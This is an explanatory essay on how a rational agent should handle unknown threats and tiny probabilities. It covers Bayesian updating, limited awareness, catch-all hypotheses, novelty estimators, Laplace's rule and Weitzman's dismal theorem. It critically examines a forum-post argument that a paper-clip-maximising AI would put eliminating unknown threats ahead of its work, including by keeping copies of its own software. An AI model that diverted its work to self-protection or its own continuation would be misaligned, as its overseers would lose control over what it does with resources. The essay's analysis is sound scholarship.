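# Unknown threats and tiny probabilities: how a rational agent should update and when it should act

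## What does it mean to act on a threat that one cannot name?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. An agent is anything that has aims and picks actions to further them, such as a person, a firm or a machine. In the standard theory, the agent weighs each possible result of an action by its probability, which works well enough for familiar dangers such as rain, fire and worn machinery. Dangers that nobody has described are harder to handle. No agent can list everything that might go wrong, something missing from the list might be very bad, and a bad enough result counts for a lot in the calculation even when its probability is tiny. It is therefore an open question whether a rational agent should put its safety from unknown dangers ahead of its ordinary work, and some writers on artificial intelligence believe that a capable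 machine would do so.

Suppose a machine runs a paper-clip factory. Every morning it divides the factory's steel, electricity and labour between production, which makes clips, and protection, which keeps the factory able to make them. Protection includes sprinklers, guards, spare parts and copies of the machine's own software. Steel used for spare parts can't be used for clips, so the machine needs a way to decide how much effort a given danger deserves. That depends on how strongly it should believe in the danger and how much the damage would matter.

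### Credence, and how evidence moves it

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If the machine has a credence of 0.01 that a bearing in its main press is failing, it is 1% confident of this. When several possibilities are mutually exclusive and cover every case, the credences in them should add up to 1. The usual argument for this rule is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If the agent treats those figures as fair prices, it will pay $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to get $100 and loses $5 whatever happens.

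The rule matters for unknown dangers because it fixes an agent's total credence at 1. An agent that divides all of it between the dangers it can name and "no danger at all" leaves none for dangers it cannot name.

Credences should also change as evidence comes in. The credence before the evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. The simplest way to get from one to the other uses odds, meaning the credence that something is so divided by the credence that it is not. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Bayes’ rule* gives the formula that forensic scientists use:

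posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a vibration alarm goes off on the press. The alarm goes off on 90% of days when the bearing is failing and 3% of days when it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.03, or 30. A prior of 0.01 that the bearing is failing means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying the prior odds by 30 gives posterior odds of 30 to 99, which is a credence of 30/129, or about 0.23. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* calls this step a "Bayesian update".

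The alarm catches nine failures in ten, but the bearing is failing on only about 23% of the days it goes off, because sound bearings are much more common than failing ones. In 10,000 days like this one, the bearing is failing on 100, and the alarm goes off on 90 of them. The bearing is sound on the other 9,900 days, and the alarm goes off on 297 of those. Most of the 387 alarms are therefore false.

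The prior matters just as much when it is tiny. If the machine had started with a credence of one in a billion, the same alarm would have multiplied it by thirty, to about three in a hundred million. If it had started at exactly zero, neither this alarm nor a stronger one would have raised it, since any multiple of zero is zero.

### Utility, and a decision at one in a billion

Utility is a number for how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. It need not be proportional to money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* takes an example from Daniel Bernoulli (1738), in which a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper cannot. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The standard advice is to choose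 the act with the highest expected utility.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The same article gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry but burdened with the umbrella has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

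Suppose each crate of clips is worth one unit of utility to the factory machine, no matter how many crates there are already. The factory makes a million crates a day and should last another 5,000 days, so its future is worth 5 billion crates. The machine has a credence of one in a billion in some danger that would destroy the factory before it makes another crate. A precaution that uses up one crate would stop this danger completely.

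| | The danger is real (0.000000001) | The danger is not real (0.999999999) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 4,999,999,999 | 4,999,999,999 | 4,999,999,999 |
| Do without it | 0 | 5,000,000,000 | 4,999,999,995 |

The precaution saves four crates on average, although it will almost certainly be a waste. We can get the same answer faster by multiplying the credence by the loss, which gives five crates, and comparing that with the cost of one crate. If *p* is the credence, *L* the loss and *c* the cost, a precaution that works completely is worth taking whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently, when *L* is greater than *c* / *p*.

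At a probability of one in a billion, the loss has to be more than a billion times the output the precaution uses up. If the precaution took a whole day's output, a million crates, it would be worth taking only against a loss of more than a thousand trillion crates, which is 200,000 times everything the factory will ever make. A machine with one factory should turn it down. But a machine that expects to keep building other factories for a very long time has far more to lose, and the formula sets no upper limit on *L*.

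### Three kinds of ignorance

The failing bearing is a known threat of uncertain probability. The machine can describe what would go wrong and how bad it would be. It lacks only a firm figure for how likely the failure is, which the alarm helps it estimate.

Now suppose that three other clip factories in the region stop operating within a month and nobody reports why. The machine then suspects a threat of unknown kind. It cannot say what stopped the other factories, but it can have a credence that something will stop its own, and raise that credence when a fourth stops.

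A threat the machine has never conceived of is a different case, because the machine lacks even a vague description of it and so has no credence in it. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition limited awareness. On their definition, an agent is aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. An agent can therefore be unaware of something because it is absent-minded or because it lacks the concept. In one of their examples, a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, is considering releasing a moth that may eat it. She is 90% confident that the moth will eat the cactus and 10% confident that it will not. Her credences are consistent and add up to 1, but it has never occurred to her that the moth might eat the native plants instead and become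 a pest itself. She may also be unaware of some of her options, such as a chemical that kills only the cactus.

Sometimes thinking harder would not have revealed the missing consideration. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson point out that coal's effect on the climate, now one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower, played no part in the decision.

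Being unaware of a threat is different from giving it a credence of zero. An agent that gives a threat zero credence has considered it and is certain that it is absent, while an agent that is unaware of the threat has no opinion either way. The conservationist, for example, has no view on whether the moth will leave native plants alone. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) captures this difference by defining awareness so that an agent is aware of an event only if it is also aware of the event's not happening. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that agents with limited reasoning ability, including early advanced AI systems, may entirely fail to conceive of some relevant hypotheses.

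A danger that has never entered an agent's thinking cannot affect its choices, but the agent can still act on the knowledge that its list of dangers is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson observe that agents can predict *that* they will become aware of new possibilities even though they cannot predict *which*. The factory machine can look back over the dangers it has discovered in past years, notice that each was once missing from its list, and conclude that others are probably missing now. It understands the claim "Something I have not thought of could destroy the factory" and can have a credence in it, even though it cannot identify the particular danger.

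If the machine cannot describe a danger, it can only take measures that would help in many different cases, rather than specific ones like installing sprinklers against fire. It could build a second factory far away, keep a reserve of steel, store copies of its software in several places, or do research to discover new dangers. It also has to guess how well such measures would work. The table assumed that the precaution stops the danger completely, and nobody can check that assumption for an unknown kind of danger.

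### The argument in four premises

The argument that unknown threats should come first appears mostly in short online posts. *AGI is impossible to control*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, describes how an artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) might reason. The machine would reason that it does not know what it does not know, that there might be threats among those unknown things, and that it must therefore find and eliminate threats. One reader, Kristijonas Cyras, replied that the conclusion does not follow from the first two steps.

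The forum post *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* argues that nobody can rule out an outcome of infinite utility, so its probability is greater than zero and it must dominate everything the agent does. This is close to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether it exists. But as one commenter noted, an act with a small chance of an infinite loss and a large chance of an infinite gain seems to have no defined expected utility. The argument is easier to examine if every loss is finite but there is no largest one. That brings it nearer to Pascal's mugging, which LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, describes as the finite counterpart of the wager. In that form the argument has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

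1. *The agent cannot be certain that no threat exists beyond those it knows.* The factory machine may have run for years without trouble, and it still has not examined every way in which a factory can come to an end. The question to ask here is how far a record without disaster can lower the probability of one, and whether any record could be long enough to bring it to zero.

2. *So the agent must give such a threat a positive probability.* If its credence in "no unknown threat" is below 1, and the credences have to add up to 1, then something is left over for "some unknown threat". This takes for granted that the agent has a credence in the matter in the first place. Bayesians, who hold that rational belief follows the rules of probability, also disagree among themselves about whether every claim that could be true or false needs a credence strictly between 0 and 1. What has to be settled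 is what probability an agent should give to a threat that nobody has thought of.

3. *The possible loss has no limit.* Whatever loss one states, a larger one is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its article on the rivals of expected utility, counts infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory. Whether an agent may cap its utilities, so that beyond some point no loss counts as any worse, is the test of this premise.

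4. *So protection should come first.* Whatever the cost *c* and however small the credence *p*, some possible loss is greater than *c* / *p*, and against a loss of that size the precaution is worth its price. The step works only if *p* stays put while *L* grows, so one has to ask whether larger losses deserve smaller credences, and how much smaller. One also has to ask whether an agent may ignore the smallest probabilities, and whether an imagined threat that calls for protection is balanced by another that protection would make worse. What a real machine would do is a further matter. A LessWrong commenter, gerardus mercator, quotes the claim that a machine built to maximize paper clips "should take care of these threats before actually producing paper clips", and rejects it on the ground that such a machine does things in order to maximize paper clips.

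## What probability should an agent give to a threat nobody has thought of?

The second premise of the argument says that if an agent cannot rule out an unknown threat, it must give one a positive probability. Bayesians who accept this premise usually base it on a principle called regularity. Under regularity, an agent gives credence 0 only to contradictions and credence 1 only to logical truths, and every other claim it considers gets a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this idea Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

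The main reason to obey the rule is that no evidence can raise a credence of zero. If the factory machine has zero credence in earthquakes, it will remain certain that there are none while the floor shakes. Even if it somehow became certain of the earthquake, it could not use conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, to update its other credences. Under conditionalisation, an agent that learns *A* sets its new credence in *B* to its old credence in "*A* and *B*" divided by its old credence in *A*, which is undefined if the old credence in *A* was zero. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, leave open what an agent should do in that case.

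Critics reply that some possibilities must have probability zero. Suppose a machine cuts a metre of wire at a random point. At most nine points can each have a probability above 1/10, since ten would add up to more than 1, and at most 999 can each have a probability above 1/1,000. Continuing this way, we can list every point with positive probability. But even an infinite list can't include every point on the wire, so nearly all the points have probability zero, even though the machine has to cut somewhere. Some defenders of regularity answer with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary fraction. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that these don't help. If someone tosses a fair coin every second forever, the probability that every toss lands heads is half the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. Yet the two endless runs of heads differ only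 in when they start, so they should be equally probable, and the only number equal to its own half is zero.

These objections concern infinitely precise outcomes. "Something I have not thought of will stop this factory within a year" is a broad claim, and a machine that gave it zero credence would be badly overconfident. The premise is therefore sound for *some* unknown threat, but regularity only requires a credence above zero, so one in five satisfies it and so does one in a trillion trillion. Regularity also sets no minimum positive credence, since an agent could describe an endless series of new threats and give them credences of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, all positive, without the total ever reaching 1/2.

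Regularity also doesn't apply to a particular threat that the agent has never conceived of. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, shows how to tell this unawareness apart from zero credence by the agent's choices. An agent that is certain there will be no earthquake cares only about what a bet pays if none happens. An agent that has never conceived of earthquakes doesn't care what the bet pays in either case.

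### Do unknowable truths help the argument?

Some people who want to prioritize unknown threats appeal to mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a mechanical procedure could list, then it contains a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a much shorter argument that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody can know. Suppose *p* is true and nobody ever knows it. Then the sentence "*p* is true and nobody ever knows *p*" is also true. To know that sentence, somebody would have to know *p*, which would make the second half false, so nobody can know it.

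The appeal to unknowable truths doesn't show that "an enormous threat exists" has some probability, because the existence of such truths is no reason to suspect that this is one of them. Similarly, some numbers above a billion are prime, but that is no reason to suspect that a billion and two is prime. Gödel's sentences are about arithmetic, and a stronger system can prove them. In Fitch's argument, *p* may be an ordinary truth, such as one stating the number of steel filings on the factory floor last Tuesday, which anyone could have counted but nobody did. If a machine had no credence in a particular threat before reading Gödel and Fitch, their arguments give it no reason to form one, and they don't supply a figure.

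### The catch-all hypothesis

The machine can reserve some credence for the hypothesis that none of its stated hypotheses is true, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Its list then covers every case, so its credences can properly add up to 1, but updating them is difficult.

In the example of the three neighbouring factories that stopped operating, the machine assigns a probability of 0.1 to "something else" and the rest to a power failure or a strike. A lorry driver then reports that the lights are on in all three factories and the workers are at their posts.

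| Hypothesis | Credence before the report | Probability of the report if the hypothesis is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power failure | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Strike | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Something else | 0.1 | ? | ? |

To get its new credences, the machine should divide each product by the sum of all three, but it can't fill in the last row. "Something else" covers many different causes, some of which would make the report very likely and others almost impossible. The right entry is an average over all these causes, weighted by their probabilities, but the machine hasn't thought of any of them. If the missing figure is 0, the credence in "something else" falls to 0. If it is 0.02, the credence rises only to about 0.12, and if it is 1, the credence rises to 0.87. The machine therefore can't tell from the report whether to worry about an unknown cause.

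We can still compare the named hypotheses. A power failure is now four times as probable as a strike, whatever figure goes in the last row. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that scientists should settle for such comparisons and leave out the catch-all. That may be enough for choosing between two theories, but a machine deciding how much steel to use for general protection needs a figure for the catch-all too.

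Some philosophers think catch-alls are defensible despite this difficulty. Steele and Stefánsson describe earlier proposals by Patrick Maher, who gave a positive probability to each theory that scientists have yet to formulate, and by Henderson and colleagues, who arranged such placeholders in a fixed hierarchy. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls and the orthodox Bayesianism that uses them. On her view, an agent that becomes aware of something new has learned to distinguish cases it used to lump together. This gives the catch-all a legitimate place in the theory, but the machine still has to estimate how likely its evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Probably the best it can do is to check how often past surprises came with evidence like this.

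### Estimating how often new kinds turn up

The machine also has to decide how much credence to reserve in the first place, and here its records can help. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose the machine has logged 1,000 incidents, and 15 kinds of incident appear in the log exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is

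kinds seen once / incidents observed = 15 / 1,000 = 1.5%

We can see why this is sensible by taking each incident out of the log in turn and checking whether the other 999 include one of the same kind. If they don't, the incident would have been new had it come last. This is true of exactly the 15 incidents whose kind appears once, so 15 of the 1,000 would have been new. We can infer little about what is missing from kinds that appear often, but a log full of one-off events is evidence that many other rare kinds have yet to come up.

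The estimate assumes that incidents arise independently from a stable mixture of kinds, and that the log records every incident. Installing new machinery can change the mixture, which violates the first assumption. The second fails for any surviving factory, because its log cannot include an incident that destroyed it. The estimate also depends on how finely the machine classifies incidents. If it files every fire under "fire", few kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will be low. If it classifies fires by room, hour and appliance so that every incident is unique, the estimate will be 100%. If no kind appears only once, the estimate will be zero, which an agent that obeys Cromwell's rule should not adopt as its credence.

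The 1.5% is the chance that the next incident is of a new kind, however much harm it does. Two factories with the same counts get the same estimate, even if the new incidents were jammed staplers at one and explosions at the other. To calculate an expected loss, the machine also needs an estimate of how bad new kinds of incident tend to be. If it multiplied 1.5% by the worst loss it can imagine, it would be treating every new kind of incident as a catastrophe.

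Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes the credences an agent could have about novelty. An agent that cannot name future discoveries can still label them by when they first occur. It can then have a credence in "the third incident will be of the same kind as the first", or in "the third will be unlike both earlier ones". Schipper's central assumption is that the order of events doesn't matter, so a repeat followed by a novelty is as probable as a novelty followed by a repeat.

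The oldest rule of this sort comes from Augustus De Morgan in 1838. After *T* observations, the chance that the next one is new is 1/(*T* + 1). After 1,000 incidents this gives about 0.1%, a fifteenth of the Good-Turing figure. A later rule, named after the geneticist Warren Ewens, replaces the 1 with an adjustable number θ (theta), so the chance becomes θ/(*T* + θ). With θ set at 15, it is about 1.5%. In both rules, it makes no difference how many novelties the agent has met. A more general rule by Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell lets past novelties count:

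chance of a new kind = (α × kinds seen so far + θ) / (*T* + θ)

Here α (alpha) is at least 0 and less than 1. If the machine has seen 40 kinds in its 1,000 incidents, and sets α at 0.3 and θ at 3, the chance is 15/1,003, again about 1.5%. The larger α is, the more each discovery leads the agent to expect others. Schipper proves that an agent whose choices among bets meet certain conditions must be following this rule, and shows how to work out its α and θ from those choices. He doesn't show which values are right. A machine with a long log can check its settings against experience, but one that has seen only a handful of incidents depends heavily on its starting assumptions. Like the Good-Turing estimate, all three rules give only the chance that something new will occur, and don't describe what it will be.

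### Making room for a new possibility

Awareness growth occurs when an agent thinks of a new possibility and adds it to those she has credences in. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone wondering what film the local cinema is showing. She knows it will be in French or German, and she assumes it is a thriller or a comedy. If it occurs to her that the language may be easy or difficult, each of her old possibilities splits in two. Steele and Stefánsson call this refinement. If it occurs to her that the film may be a drama, she has found a possibility outside her old ones, and they call this expansion.

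Conditionalisation can't handle an expansion, because if her credences in "thriller" and "comedy" added up to 1, conditionalising can never give "drama" a positive probability. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule that keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratio. Suppose the factory machine assigns credences of 0.6 to fire and 0.4 to theft as the cause of its next shutdown. It then adds software faults to the list and gives them 0.1. That leaves 0.9 for the old threats, so fire gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and theft gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Fire is still one and a half times as probable as theft. The rule is called "reverse" because the agent adds a possibility and scales down the others, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning it rules out possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion.

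The machine chose the 0.1 for software faults. It could have chosen 0.001 or 0.7 and kept the same ratio between fire and theft, so reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how probable a new threat is. It only requires the probabilities of the known threats to shrink in proportion to make room for the new one. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) consider agents that expect to make discoveries. Such an agent assigns a probability to coming across unknown consequences and a utility to those consequences, even though it can't imagine them and they may not exist.

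An agent often becomes aware of a possibility and learns something about it at the same moment. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) gives the example of a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. He cannot simply conditionalise, because he had no credence in C2. In Piermont's solution, the patient first divides his credence in C between the variants, say 1/8 each, and then conditionalises on not having C2. Removing C2's 1/8 leaves 7/8, so his new credences are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A remains twice as probable as B, as it should, because the news had no bearing on that comparison. But his credence in A can end up anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3, depending on how he divides his credence in C.

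Some discoveries constrain an agent's new credences much less. Suppose the factory machine learns that a kind of chip fault it had never conceived of has affected all its sensors. The fault bears on fire, theft and every other danger, and none of the machine's old hypotheses settles whether it is present. Piermont calls such evidence a paradigm shift. His rule then requires only that anything with zero credence stays at zero, and all other credences may rise or fall by any amount. This is appropriate because the machine had assigned no credences to how such a fault would relate to the dangers on its list. Bayesian consistency therefore offers the least guidance for the most unfamiliar discoveries.

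### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson think that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever a new possibility is relevant to the choice between old ones. In their example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests a possibility that had not occurred to you, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely *relative to* warm friendship, so it would be perverse to keep the old ratio between the two. Similarly, Einstein's special theory of relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in old claims about what measurements of the speed of light would show.

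Refinement can change the ratios too. When the cinemagoer realises that films differ in how hard their language is, she also thinks that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and will have picked an easy one. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, "thriller" becomes more probable relative to "comedy". A defender could split each example into two steps: first her awareness grows and the ratios stay the same, then she separately changes her mind. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing happens at the second step that could explain the change.

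Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two cases to raise a more general problem. In one, you are staying at a flat where your friend Bob lives with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Bob is the only tenant you know of, and you have a credence of 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Then you realise there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to lower both credences equally, say to 0.4 each, and give 0.2 to the other tenant. Your credence that the singer is *a tenant* then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

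In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that every coin of this type has a lion on its tails side, so your credence is 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in the lion. You then realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. This time all the credence for Stonehenge should come from the lion. You might move to 0.45 for the lion and 0.05 for Stonehenge, but heads stays at 0.5.

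The credences in the two cases started with exactly the same structure, but the right revisions differ, so no rule that uses only the old credences can get both right. Strict reverse Bayesianism gets both wrong. "Bob" and "a tenant" began with equal credences, so they would have to stay equal, which leaves no credence for the other tenant. Mahtani concludes that agents have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time guest in what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the same small flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of the possibility, so the difference must come from something already present in their outlook.

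Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, distinguishes a change in what an agent can conceive of from a change in its credences. He argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second.

Mahtani's cases show that thinking of a new danger need not raise an agent's total probability of harm. Suppose the factory machine has a credence of 0.02 that its factory will shut down this year, all of it assigned to fire, and then thinks of floods. If it got 0.02 by adding up the causes it knew of, the total should rise, as with the other tenant. If it got 0.02 from how often factories shut down for any reason, that figure already included floods, so the total should stay the same and some of fire's share should move to floods, as with the lion. A machine that always adds new dangers to its total will raise its estimate each time it thinks of one, even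 when the estimate already covered it.

### Can an agent expect to become more worried?

One might still argue for pessimism in advance: the machine knows only some of the dangers, so if it knew more, it would be more afraid. For ordinary learning, a simple result called conservation of expected evidence rules this out. If *E* is some evidence that may or may not turn up, then

credence now = (chance of *E* × credence after *E*) + (chance of no *E* × credence after no *E*)

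The vibration alarm on the press illustrates this balance. The machine starts with a credence of 0.01 that a bearing is failing. The alarm goes off on 3.87% of days, which raises the credence to about 0.23, and stays silent on the other 96.13%, which lowers it to about 0.001. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the average is still 0.01. The machine can expect its credence to fall slightly on most days and rise sharply on a few, but it can't expect a rise or fall on average. If it expected an average rise, it would already have reason to be more confident and should raise its credence immediately.

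The machine can expect a survey of unfamiliar dangers to lengthen its list of threats, but it can't coherently expect the survey to raise its overall credence that the factory will shut down this year. If it does expect the findings to raise that credence, its credence should already be higher.

The same balance can hold even when the machine may observe something new. Suppose three of the first nine incidents were fires. Under De Morgan's rule, the next incident has a 3/10 chance of being a fire and a 1/10 chance of being something new. If it is a fire, the chance of fire for the following incident rises to 4/11. Otherwise that chance falls to 3/11, even if the incident was a novelty. The expected chance is therefore 0.3 × 4/11 + 0.7 × 3/11 = 0.3, the same as before. This works because the machine set aside credence for something new before it happened. A machine would break the balance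 if it gave all its credence to fire and theft and scaled both down each time it thought of another threat, since these revisions could only lower its credences in the old threats.

However, conservation of expected evidence assumes that the agent has a credence in each thing it might learn and a view about what would follow from it. An agent can predict that it will have a new idea, but it has no credences conditional on an idea it doesn't yet have. Before you thought of the surprise party, you had no opinion about how a party would affect the probability of the supposed affair, so there was nothing to average. Pettigrew notes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that philosophers have a range of arguments for how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. The machine can therefore expect bad news from new ideas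 without violating conservation of expected evidence.

But that is not a reason to expect it. To predict whether its next discovery will raise or lower its estimate of the factory's safety, the machine can look at how earlier discoveries changed that estimate. If most of the new dangers it thought of turned out to be minor, it has some reason to expect the next one to be minor too. If they usually showed that the factory was less safe than it had believed, it should lower its estimate now, before it knows what the next danger is.

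## How far can a record without disaster lower that probability?

A long run without trouble is the most natural evidence against an unknown threat. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much such a run should count for. His rule of succession covers any event that either happens or doesn't on each of a series of occasions. An agent can use it for something that has never happened because, unlike the Good-Turing estimate, it doesn't require a log of varied incidents.

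### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose the factory machine is estimating the probability that something will destroy the factory tomorrow. It assumes that the days are independent and that each has the same unknown chance of destruction, *q*. Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior, under which *q* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

We can get the rule by picturing points on a line. Pick a random point between 0 and 1 for *q*, then another random point for each day, and let a day end in disaster if its point falls below *q*. After *n* safe days there are *n* + 1 points on the line, and *q* is the lowest of them. Tomorrow's point is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 2 places in the order, and only the lowest place brings disaster. So

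chance of disaster tomorrow = 1 / (*n* + 2)

After 10,000 safe days, or a little over 27 years, this is 1/10,002. The machine would need about a billion safe days, or 2.7 million years, to reach the credence of one in a billion that it had in its earlier decision. Small daily chances also add up. By the same reasoning, the chance of a disaster at some point in the next *m* days is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1), which is about one in three for the 5,000 days the factory should have left.

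The uniform prior is a strange choice for a factory, because it puts the chance of destruction on the first day at one in two. Statisticians often use a wider family, the Beta priors, which have two adjustable positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The agent starts as if it had already seen *a* disasters and *b* safe days. After *n* safe days, the chance of disaster the next day is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*), and the uniform prior is the case where *a* and *b* are both 1.

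| Prior | Chance on the first day | After 10,000 safe days | After 1,000,000 safe days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 (uniform) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,002 | 1 in 1,000,002 |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,002 | 1 in 2,000,002 |
| *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,100 | 1 in 100,000,100 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,010,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

After the same 10,000 days, the highest of these chances is about a hundred times the lowest. The record hardly affects the last prior, because a machine that expects one disaster in a million days learns little from 10,000 days without one. But once the record is much longer than *a* + *b*, doubling it halves each of the four chances.

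The chance falls faster if the machine starts with a credence of one half that the disaster is impossible and spreads the other half uniformly over *q*. After *n* safe days, the chance is 1/(*n* + 2)², or about one in a hundred million after 10,000 days. This prior could be reasonable for a single named danger, such as a gas pocket under the floor, which may not be there. It is much harder to defend for "something I have not thought of", since the machine would need to start out 50% confident that nothing at all could destroy the factory.

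The factory's future is worth 5 billion crates. Under the uniform prior, the expected loss from a disaster tomorrow is about 500,000 crates even after 27 safe years, so the machine should give up nearly half a day's output for one day of complete protection. Under the last prior in the table, it should give up only about 5,000 crates. Under either prior, the expected loss shrinks as the record lengthens if the stakes stay the same. If the value of the future and the length of the record both double, the expected loss stays about the same. No finite record brings the chance of disaster to zero, so the expected loss can always be large if enough is at stake.

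Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. Assuming the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident. His rule is for an agent that knows only the count. Like the Good-Turing estimate, it also assumes stable conditions, so 10,000 safe days with an old boiler are no evidence that a new kind is safe.

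### When the size of the loss is uncertain too

Laplace's rule treats the disaster as a single event of known size. Often an agent must also learn from a limited record how bad a disaster could be. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and proved a result he called the dismal theorem.

His model has two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption, the goods and services people use, is 1 today. Future consumption is uncertain, and the model works with its logarithm, so each tenfold fall is an equal step. If the logarithm follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and we know its spread, the curve's thin tail makes enormous falls so improbable that they barely affect the average.

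In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, *n*. A very wide spread always remains possible, because a wide distribution can produce a run of mild results by luck. To predict the next outcome, a Bayesian averages over all the possible spreads, weighting each by its credence. The wide ones get little weight, but they supply nearly all the probability of extreme outcomes. The average is Student's *t*-distribution, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. At a large distance *x* from the centre, the curve falls in proportion to 1/*x*^(*n* + *k*), where *k* is a measure of prior knowledge.

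The theorem also depends on how much people mind being poor. Economists commonly use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, under which each equal cut in consumption does more harm than the last. At the level of risk aversion Weitzman uses in his illustrations, utility is −1 divided by consumption, up to a constant, so every tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss about ten times as bad.

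Each further tenfold fall from the centre makes the loss ten times as large, but reduces the probability by a smaller and smaller factor. Suppose *n* + *k* is 50. An outcome eleven falls away is about 117 times less probable than one ten falls away, so it adds less to the expected loss. But an outcome 101 falls away is only 1.6 times less probable than one 100 falls away, so it adds about six times as much. Beyond that distance, each further fall adds more than the one before, so the expected loss is infinite. More observations move the point where the additions start to grow further out, but never eliminate it. Weitzman's measure, the amount of today's consumption people would give up for one extra guaranteed unit in the future, is also infinite.

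If consumption fell tenfold a hundred times over, humanity would have far less than one atom left to consume, so it is reasonable to doubt that such outcomes should decide anything. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, or floor, based on what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that value is about 100 times consumption per head, the floor is 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. The floor makes all the results finite, and if it is held fixed, enough observations will bring the calculation to the right answer. But nobody knows where the floor should be, and the formal theorem is that, for a given number of observations, the result grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

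The theorem does not apply to the factory machine as described so far. The machine values every crate equally, so it has no risk aversion, and it can lose at most 5 billion crates.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the theorem applied only narrowly. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he credited Weitzman with an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of cases. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he likewise held that the expected loss is indefinitely large only "under limited conditions" on uncertainty and preferences. The conditions might fail because the prior makes wide spreads improbable enough to thin the tail, or because utility has a floor, which makes the worst loss finite.

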